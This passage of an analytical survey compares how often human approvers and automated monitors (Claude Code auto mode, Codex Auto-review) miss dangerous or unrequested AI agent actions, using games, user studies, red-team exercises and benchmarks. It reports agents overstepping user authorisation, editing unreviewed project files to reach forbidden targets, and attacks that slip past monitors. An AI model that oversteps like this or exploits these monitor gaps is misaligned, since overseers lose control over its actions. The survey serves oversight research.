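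About 34% of the commands were threats. A follow-up post, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports the results of over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed 33.7% of threats, but some kinds were much easier to catch than others:

| Type of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
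| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package whose name imitates a popular one | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task's scope | Reading cloud credentials | 35.0% |

The average weights each play equally. The share of all threats that players missed was probably a little lower, because the miss rates in three of the four categories are below 33.7%.

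The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`. `npm run` starts a script that the project itself defines under a short name, so its effect depends on a file that the agent may have edited earlier. Here the script sent data to an outside server, and 64.7% of players approved it even though the game printed the script in the agent's history, just above the prompt. Players missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that send out data or run outside code.

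Players also blocked many harmless commands. These are the ones that scalex.dev lists as routinely blocked:

| Harmless command | What it does | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| `npm config set registry https://npm.internal` | Makes the computer download packages from an internal server | 59% |
| `rm -rf dist/` | Deletes the output of an earlier build | 45% |
| `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` | Stops the program that is using a particular network port | 43% |

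Players therefore blocked an ordinary cleanup command more often than `npm run analyze` (35%). Many seem to have judged commands by how they looked. Programmers know `rm -rf` as the command that wipes disks, and many type `npm run` every day. Similarly, the code reviewers in Braz and colleagues' first experiment caught a well-known flaw far more often than an obscure one.

Some of the game's labels are debatable. `cat ~/.zshrc` prints a settings file where some programmers keep passwords. The game treated it as a threat, and 45.9% of players approved it, but they couldn't know what was in the user's file. The first command labeled harmless in the table would be an attack if the address belonged to someone hostile.

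scalex.dev doesn't give a false-alarm rate for all the harmless commands together, so nobody can calculate d′ for the game. The results do show that some players caught threats by blocking nearly everything. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so without blocking more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything. Catching every threat was also easier than it sounds, since an average play had about ten commands, of which three or four were threats. Someone with a two-in-three chance of catching each threat would catch three out of three about 30% of the time.

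Miss rates fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end of the minute. scalex.dev grouped the plays by how many commands the player completed, and the pattern appeared in every group. This avoids a weakness of Anthropic's experiment, in which hasty testers may have made up more of the group that saw the dangerous command late, so the rise in the game is more likely to reflect a change in individual players' behaviour. That change may not be fatigue, because players could have rushed to answer a few more prompts before the clock ran out, as scalex.dev points out. One minute is also too short to show what happens over a working day.

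The overall miss rate doesn't transfer easily to real work. Players chose to take part and had none of their own files at stake. They knew that some commands would be threats, which should have made them readier to deny, but they had only about six seconds per command. The figures also count plays rather than people, so anyone who played repeatedly could have learned to recognise the game's 37 threats. A few players sent invented scores directly to the game's server, including one for 465 commands in a minute. The differences between commands are more informative than the overall rate, because players saw all the commands under the same conditions.

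### Unrequested actions in a simulated day

Agents also handle email, travel and shopping for people who can't read shell commands. Ting Yan studied such people in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In August 2026, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other seven went beyond the goals. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

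Each participant used one of three permission systems:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had a model screen the actions first. It allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participant.
- 35 people wrote rules beforehand. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

The table gives the share of prompts for each of the seven extra actions that people approved:

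| Extra action | Every action prompted | Model screened first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
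| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who saw a prompt for every action denied 59.7% of the extra actions and 5.9% of the required ones (the false-alarm rate). These rates give a d′ of about 1.8, so participants could clearly tell the two kinds of action apart. Some of the required actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, were very easy to recognise as part of the task, which probably helped.

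#### Screening by a model

The model passed all seven extra actions to the participants, along with only three of the 11 required ones. Participants then approved 46.1% of the extra actions, slightly more than the group without a model did, but the difference could be due to chance. They approved this many despite a hint in their instructions, which said that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure about.

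The model's detection was perfect, but the combined system had a miss rate of 46.1% because the model could only refer actions to a person. If it had blocked all ten instead, none of the extra actions would have gone ahead, but the user would have had no ride to the airport. Seven actions are too few to establish how good the model was, since a model that missed 30% of such actions would still catch all seven about 8% of the time.

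#### User-written rules

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 extra actions that the system asked them about.

The 66.8% leaves out actions that a rule had already decided. "Never" rules blocked 31 extra actions and "allow" rules let 15 through. Counting these, 148 of 245 extra actions (60.4%) went ahead. This matters because the people most worried about their data had often chosen "never" and so didn't see the prompt. The overall rate is still about 20 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval about 8 to 32) than for people who answered every prompt, so who saw the prompts doesn't fully explain the difference. The gap of about 15 points between the rules and the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

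It is unclear why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that they had already dealt with the risks, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, and their ratings of control did not differ reliably between groups.

Both actions in the private information category went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything the task needed. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, because they didn't know which requests would come.

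#### Assignment and ethics review

The website assigned the first participants to groups at random, but Yan later recruited more people only for the rules group. The initial sample had 16 people in the rules group and 34 and 44 in the other two. In that sample alone, the rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than people who answered every prompt, so the later recruits did not cause the result.

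The initial rules group is still a concern because it had only 16 of the 94 people, which would very rarely happen by chance if each group was equally likely. More people may have quit the rules version because it had an extra set-up step, and those who stayed may have been different. This affects the 66.8% figure more than the 40.3% and 46.1%, which come entirely from randomly assigned participants.

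No ethics board reviewed the study, because Yan had no institutional sponsor and no access to a board. Participants gave informed consent, could stop at any time and supervised a simulation that touched no real accounts, so the risk to them was low. No independent body checked these protections, but that isn't a reason to doubt the numbers. Yan registered the main analyses in advance, but not the comparison of approval rates at the prompt.

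### Whether approving a helpful extra is an error

Counting every approved extra as a miss is questionable. In the group that saw every prompt, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport. Nobody had asked for the call, but it was free and might have been useful, and the prompt described it accurately. A user who reads such a prompt and agrees has arguably extended the task.

Lim and Neo (2026) take this view when judging coding agents in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They instruct graders to consider whether an action was necessary, whether it would surprise a reasonable user and whether it broke a stated limit. If the user approves an extra action before the agent takes it, it counts as within the agent's mandate. The airport call was unnecessary, but it probably wouldn't surprise many people and it broke no stated limit. Once the user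 had approved it, the agent would have done nothing wrong.

This is a sensible way to judge an agent, which has behaved well if it asks first, but it doesn't work for judging approvers. If approval always makes an action legitimate, nobody can approve the wrong thing, and the miss rate is zero by definition.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if it is outside what the user's original prompt explicitly or implicitly authorised and either changes something or reads from a place listed in advance as sensitive. The definition doesn't depend on later approval. Deleting the only backup of a password file during a general tidy-up would qualify.

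This definition is hard to apply because someone must decide what a prompt implicitly authorises. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether they included a passage stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the runs without the passage and in none of the runs with it. Approvers may have a similar problem when a task has no stated limits, because they have to decide whether an extra action serves the task's purpose.

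Participants' own wishes provide another standard for judging their approvals. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants which things an assistant should do automatically, do only after asking, or never do. In the rules group, the system later asked participants about 56 extra actions of kinds they had said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of them (43%), and 17 of the 35 people did this at least once. Some may have clicked without thinking, but others may have changed their minds once they saw a specific request. For example, the earlier question about private messages described reading them "to fill in some details", without saying what the details were.

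People seem to consider whether an action belongs to the task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of software practitioners said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 205 people what data an assistant should share in various everyday scenarios. Their decisions depended on the context and on how much they cared about privacy. They also often granted too much or too little access, so their answers are an imperfect record of what they wanted.

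Excluding the airport call shows how much the result depends on the disagreement. Without it, the approval rates for the extra actions fall from 40.3% to 32.4% with every action prompted, from 46.1% to 39.8% with the model, and from 66.8% to 60.7% with rules. A stricter definition of danger would also exclude the two small purchases, which some people might well want. The remaining four actions are deleting the timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and posting about the trip. Their approval rates are 31.6% with every action prompted, 37.5% with the model and 60.4% with rules.

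People who answered every prompt still approved nearly a third of the actions that were hardest to justify, though not necessarily out of carelessness. Many participants must have read the descriptions, because approval rates ranged from 21% for the public post to 88% for the call. They also risked nothing, since the bank account and the messages were imaginary. The 40.3% is best understood as the share of unrequested actions that people accept, which is higher than the share they would regret.

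### What the prompt shows

An approver can also make a mistake because the prompt leaves out why an action is dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing the approver more information would help.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to check invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the approver can recognise the problem only by knowing what the file contains and what the user originally said.

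Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four interfaces:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact settings of the action, such as the file and recipient.
- The log added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order.
- The consequence summary contained the same facts as the log, but connected the relevant events in a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

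Each volunteer judged six dangerous and six harmless requests, which makes 960 decisions in total. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts:

| Interface | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
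| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The miss rate fell by more than half between the first interface and the last, but people also denied more harmless requests. With the conventional prompt, the hit rate was 45.0% and the false-alarm rate was 8.3%. With the consequence summary, they were 75.8% and 14.2%. This gives:

conventional prompt: d′ = z(0.450) − z(0.083) = −0.126 + 1.383 ≈ 1.26

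consequence summary: d′ = z(0.758) − z(0.142) = 0.701 + 1.073 ≈ 1.77

The criterion, c, fell from 0.75 to 0.19, so people became more willing to deny requests. But d′ also rose, which suggests that they got better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. If d′ had stayed at 1.26 while the false-alarm rate rose to 14.2%, the miss rate would have fallen only to about 43%. On these estimates, greater willingness to deny accounts for about 12 percentage points of the drop in the miss rate, and better discrimination for the other 19.

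Each rate comes from 120 decisions, so the increase of about 0.5 in d′ has a margin of error of about 0.5 either way. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because only 20 people used each interface and one person's decisions tend to be alike. The adjusted measure dₐ also rises, from about 0.7 to 1.6 with s = 0.5.

#### More facts or better organisation

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The miss rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points with the consequence summary. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the summary may have been no better than a log with the same facts, or even slightly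 worse.

The extra information probably helps less when people supervise their own agents, because they wrote the instructions and may remember them. The two simpler prompts did not show the user's original instructions, so the volunteers could not check a request against them. In the invoice example, even a perfectly attentive volunteer could not have known that sending the file was wrong. The 55.0% miss rate with the conventional prompt therefore partly reflects missing information rather than inattention.

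Information also helps only if people read it. Players of the scalex.dev game could see the malicious script when they approved `npm run analyze`, but they were under time pressure. The volunteers spent a median of 38.6 seconds on each decision with the log, more than twice as long as with the conventional prompt, and rated the work considerably more demanding. Someone who answers dozens of prompts a day may not keep putting that much time and effort into each one.

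Volunteers were about five seconds faster with the consequence summary than with the log, and their confidence was a somewhat better guide to whether they were right. The confidence result is more encouraging than that of the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which a new display made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. But both studies were small, and they tested different displays on different tasks.

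Volunteers did no better with the summary when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. A one-sentence summary may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. But with so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Half of the requests in the experiment were dangerous, which probably kept the volunteers alert. The researchers also supplied accurate summaries, whereas in practice software would have to produce them and would sometimes leave out the danger. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks which files the agent made from which data. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and 5 of 120 harmless cases, and returned "unknown" for 6 violations and 2 harmless cases. The violations were variations on only 24 scripted attacks, so the miss rate might be different for new attacks.

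When the monitor overlooks something, an approver who relies on the summary could be worse off than one who reads the log. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement in the summary to the events behind it and mark where evidence is missing. They have not yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

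## Published error rates of automated approvers

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the monitors in their coding agents. In the companies' own tests, miss rates range from under 1% to 17%. An independent benchmark of Anthropic's monitor found a miss rate of 81%. Most of this spread comes from the choice of test cases, but some arises because each monitor is designed to review only part of what the agent does.

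### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode skips review for read-only tools, such as file search, and for actions that the user's rules allow. It also skips review for changes to files inside the project folder, because programmers can check and undo them through version control. A monitor reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode ignores user rules that would allow almost any command, since the riskiest commands would otherwise never reach the monitor.

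The monitor is a language model that works in two stages. It first decides whether to allow or block an action without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the first stage blocks an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

The monitor's default instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as irreversible deletions and turning off logs. They also tell it to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. In Anthropic's example, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. The monitor should block the cancellation because that job could have belonged to someone else.

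The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and other actions the agent proposes). It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or the results of earlier actions, which could contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the monitor did worse on overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

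This design prevents the monitor from checking some facts. If the agent cancels a job called abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over the decisions. Most false alarms therefore lead the agent to retry without interrupting a person.

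### How Auto-review decides

Codex relies more heavily on its sandbox. Inside it, the agent can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access by default. It must request approval for anything else. Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent, which considers the user's intent, the surrounding system, the security policy and the likely consequences.

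Trębacz and colleagues wanted a separate agent to review approval requests because the main agent aims to finish the task and may treat them as obstacles. The reviewer they tested in April 2026 ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. In their tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risks and working out what the user wanted.

When Codex denies an action, the agent gets an explanation, as in Claude Code. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can also overrule a particular denial.

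The two monitors review different sets of actions. Claude Code's monitor reviews a shell command that deletes a file in the project folder, but Codex can run the same command inside its sandbox without review. Their error rates would therefore cover different parts of an agent's work even if both companies used the same test cases.

### Auto mode's results in March 2026

Anthropic first tested the monitor on three sets of actions:

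| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cuts the number of harmless actions blocked from 85 to 4 per 1,000, a drop of about 95%. It also releases some dangerous actions that the quick filter had caught, so misses on the overeager actions more than double.

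The 17% presumably means nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate for similar cases could be from about 9% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The true rate for all overeager actions may be higher, because the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and those may also be harder for a monitor to catch.

The data leaks included sending sensitive data to websites, pushing code to untrusted places and hiding passwords in web addresses. The monitor caught more of these than of the overeager actions, although many were disguised. One likely reason is that users rarely say anything the monitor could mistake for consent to a data leak.

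The 0.4% false-alarm rate is harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 actions were harmless, or say whether the sample included file searches and other actions that never reach the monitor. If it did, the rate among actions the monitor reviews would be higher.

### Changes to auto mode and the Apollo retest

By August 2026 Anthropic had given the monitor some of the information it lacked in March. Before the agent uploads code, the monitor receives information about whether the destination is public or private. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, it receives information about what could be lost. Anthropic also designed the monitor never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user requests them. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command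 personally.

Some of the changes followed a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that the monitor had missed. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, and Apollo retested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are the better test because Anthropic could have fitted the changes to the attacks it already knew. Anthropic doesn't publish a separate miss rate for the unseen attacks, but if the old version missed 12% of them, the new one would miss about 8%, so the improvement seems to extend to them.

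Anthropic also doesn't report the new version's false-alarm rate, so the monitor may simply be blocking more actions, including safe ones. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no error rates, but it raises questions that any test of them has to settle. These include whether a monitor should step in when the agent introduces a risky change or only when the change is about to take effect, and what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that lasts for hours or days. Outside researchers, including those at the UK government's AI Security Institute, have found ways to get past monitors of this kind.

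The only evidence of how often the newer versions interrupt ordinary work comes from Gusto, a customer, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But if each session had around 26 reviewed actions, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would block something in about 10% of sessions even if none of the actions were dangerous. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the monitor stops many dangerous actions at Gusto or none.

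Anthropic doesn't seem to have published error rates since August, when it reported that the monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It has kept updating Claude Code and extending auto mode to more users. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode as of 12 November. Sessions started by another program still began with manual approval.

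### Auto-review's results in April 2026

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review checked 720 and denied seven. The agent found another way to proceed after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone.

The 99.1% approval rate comes from a separate sample of requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues compared Auto-review's decisions with the users' decisions, so this figure is closer to an error rate than most approval rates are. If all of the requests were harmless, Auto-review's false-alarm rate was 0.9%. But users also approve dangerous actions, so some of the denials may have been correct.

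OpenAI measured how many dangerous actions Auto-review catches on other, mostly synthetic, data:

| Test | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection, three selected categories | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Prompt injection, all categories | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The overeager cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Auto-review's miss rate of 9.7% is lower than auto mode's 17%, but this doesn't show that auto-review is the better monitor, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. The danger may be more obvious in synthetic cases.

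The prompt-injection result depends heavily on which categories count. The 99.3% covers running an attacker's code, revealing secrets and uploading data. Adding the other categories, such as destructive deletions and tampering with data, raises the miss rate fourteenfold. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of these misses are labeling errors. But reviewing labels only where they differ from the monitor's decisions tends to make the monitor look more accurate than it is, because nobody looks for cases where the monitor and the label were both wrong.

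On MonitoringBench, a benchmark for monitors, OpenAI counted an attack as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in the session, even if that action was harmless or the rejection came after the damage. A monitor that rejected 0.9% of requests at random would reject at least one in 36% of 50-request sessions, and would be credited with catching the attack in each of them.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, used a stricter standard. A monitor got credit only if its first alarm came after the agent had committed to something harmful and before it completed the attacker's goal. On attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, all 17 monitor configurations tested did poorly by this standard, including some that scored well on conventional measures.

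OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in any of these tests, so readers can't work out the margins of error. Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also warn that it doesn't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

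In OpenAI's Codex, a person still answers approval requests unless the user chooses Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August 2026 but doesn't seem to have published error rates for that version.

### A prompt-injection test of both systems

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test both products as they stood on 17 July. The testers tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

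| Agent | Without a monitor | With a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% succeeded, on average | None succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% succeeded | 5.83% succeeded |

The perfect result with auto mode is weak evidence of how well its monitor works, because the monitor had almost nothing to stop. Without it, the Claude models still resisted almost every attack, probably all but two of 2,160 attempts.

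The test is more informative about Codex, where the share of successful attacks fell by about 70% when Auto-review was on. The sandbox may account for some of that drop, because the testers compared Auto-review with a mode that has neither Auto-review nor the sandbox. About three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still succeeded, which is much worse than the 0.7% miss rate in OpenAI's own test. However, some of the attacks may never have reached Auto-review. The testers also used their own connection to the web browser and left out the safeguards in the companies' browser tools.

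The new version of Auto-review came out too late to be included in the comparison. Anthropic paid for the comparison, but the attacks don't seem to have favoured its models, since the testers had developed the attacks against an earlier Claude model.

### Requests with unclear limits

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the highest published miss rate for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old files or restarting faulty services. Every request had a clear goal, but many left its limits vague.

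In one example, the user says "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The system contains `job-dev-4812-a`, which the agent may cancel, and `job-dev-4812-s`, which it must leave alone. Fixed rules about the ticket, the owner and the part of the system determined which targets the user had authorised, and any change to another target counted as dangerous.

Claude Code carried out the requests in April 2026, in isolated test environments with imitation tools, and attempted 253 actions that changed something:

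| | Actions | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the monitor | 160 | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped review | 93 | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All actions | 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The first row is arguably more worrying. The monitor blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the harmless ones (d′ of about −0.06). It showed no ability to tell them apart on these tasks, although given sampling error it may have a weak ability. The service-restart task inflated the false alarms because the agent retried blocked commands one by one and each retry counted again. Without that task, the rates are still 30% and 31%.

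A likely reason is that the monitor doesn't receive the results of earlier actions. It had the request about ticket 4812 and the command to cancel a job, but not the list showing whose job it was. It seems to have relied on how risky the action looked. In the parts of the system where mistakes would do more damage, it blocked more actions but was no better at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones. It blocked 25% of dangerous actions there, compared with 12% elsewhere, and 35% of harmless ones, compared with 9%.

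The second row reflects a gap in the design of auto mode, which never reviews edits inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the proper tool for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them. These edits account for 49 of the 78 misses on that task.

How much this matters elsewhere depends on what the project's files control. Deleting a job from a list doesn't normally stop the job. But many teams do manage real servers through configuration files, and an automated process may apply a change before anyone reads it. The gap still existed in October, when *Shall We Approve?* tested a later version of Claude Code. (That study replaced the monitor's usual model with GPT-5.6 Luna, so its results for the monitor don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it.)

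A Claude model labelled the 253 actions using the fixed rules. One person independently checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. If the same proportion of all the labels were wrong, there would be about 30 errors. Even if every error had counted a harmless action as a miss, the overall miss rate would still be 76%.

#### Why 81% and 17% are compatible

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic collected cases in which an agent had overstepped during ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make them hard to distinguish. They also required the exact target to be right, so an ordinary-looking cancellation of the wrong job counted as dangerous. Of their misses, 51 were edits that the monitor never saw. Excluding them lowers the miss rate only to 70.3%, so most of the difference between the two results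 must come from the cases themselves.

Neither figure is auto mode's overall miss rate, because that depends on how often real requests are as ambiguous as these, which nobody has measured.

The benchmark also can't show whether people would do better, because no one tested them as approvers on the same actions. The person who checked the labels knew the rules and wasn't answering approval prompts. A user who recognised the job names might easily spot the wrong one, but a hurried user would probably approve a plausible command that matched the request.

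The ambiguity matters because the monitor gives so much weight to what the user said. *Ajar* (2026), an independent comparison of defences for agents, had Claude Code propose various actions and recorded the monitor's decisions. Auto mode allowed every tested action that the user had asked for. Anthropic largely intended this, but it means the monitor offers little protection against a user who asks for the wrong thing.

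### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's audit of Claude Code used real flagged sessions instead of artificial test cases. The sessions came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The grading model scored harm from 0 to 10, where 0 was a fully reversible change on the user's own computer and 7 was damage like deleting records from a live database.

Anthropic reported serious unrequested harm, defined as harm graded 7 or higher, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. Manual sessions also had higher rates of harm at every other severity level it tested. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it examined, so the margin of error is unknown.

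The flagging alone could produce such a gap. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, serious harm occurred in ten sessions per mode, and the safety systems flagged all of those. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally safe. The systems might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode because those sessions run longer, or because a blocked attempt looks suspicious. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag or what share of each mode's sessions it flagged.

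Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, where level 7 harm is most likely. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people approve actions carefully. Other differences could make auto mode look worse. If its sessions are longer, for example, the agent has more chances to do damage in each one, so a comparison per action might favour auto mode even more.

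The grading adds some uncertainty, because the grading model had to infer both the damage and the user's wishes from a record of the session. Random mistakes would affect both modes, but the model may also have graded the two modes differently, because a manual session's record shows that a person approved the action, while an auto mode session's record may show that the monitor objected to something. Anthropic doesn't say whether it hid this information from the model or had people check the grades.

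Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that users' broad allow rules let through without anyone seeing a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. The audit gives some reason to think that auto mode is safer than manual approval as people actually use it, but it can't distinguish harm that people wrongly approved from harm caused by commands they were never asked about.

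## Why measured human error rates differ so widely

The miss rates that researchers have measured for people range from 7% to 94%. The table sets out the main conditions behind each figure.

| Study | Who decided | What they knew | Share dangerous or faulty | Decisions | Information shown | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhawe and Felt | Chrome and Firefox users | The browser called the page dangerous | Nearly 100% | 8.7 million | Full-page warning | 7–23% | Unknown |
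| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 146 people, mostly in software | Nothing about security | One vulnerability per file | 146 | 140 lines of code | 35% or 79%, by flaw | Unknown |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 33 reviewers | Nothing about security | Two vulnerabilities per file | 66 | 160 lines of code | 88% | Unknown |
| The same | 117 reviewers | To look for security problems | Two vulnerabilities per file | 234 | The same code, some with a checklist | 46% | Unknown |
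| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 users of a coding agent | The checks covered only basic functions | A silent defect in a third of tasks | 71 with a silent defect | Code they could run | 61% | Unknown |
| *Coding With "Enemy"* | Over 100 developers | No warning from a monitor | One sabotage attempt each | Over 100 | Code and the agent's explanations | 94% | Unknown |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 users of a web agent | To judge whether answers were right | 50% | 96 | Record of the agent's steps | 46% | 4% |
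| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Someone was evaluating them, but not on what | One prompt per session | 1,053 | The command | 86% | Unknown |
| scalex.dev | Players of a game | To tell threats from safe commands | 34% | 409,000 | The command and recent history | 34% | Unknown |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 34 people outside software | The day's goals | 39% | 612 | Plain-language description | 40% | 6% |
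| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | To approve or deny requests | 50% | 240 | Short description | 55% | 8% |
| The same | 20 volunteers | The same, plus the user's instructions | 50% | 240 | Summary of consequences | 24% | 14% |

The table leaves out the Android permission studies, because most of the errors there came from a rule that reused people's earlier answers.

The rows differ in so many ways that comparing two of them can't show why one rate is higher. Studies that changed one condition and kept the others the same are better evidence.

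### Rarity

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it occurs even when people can study each image for as long as they like.

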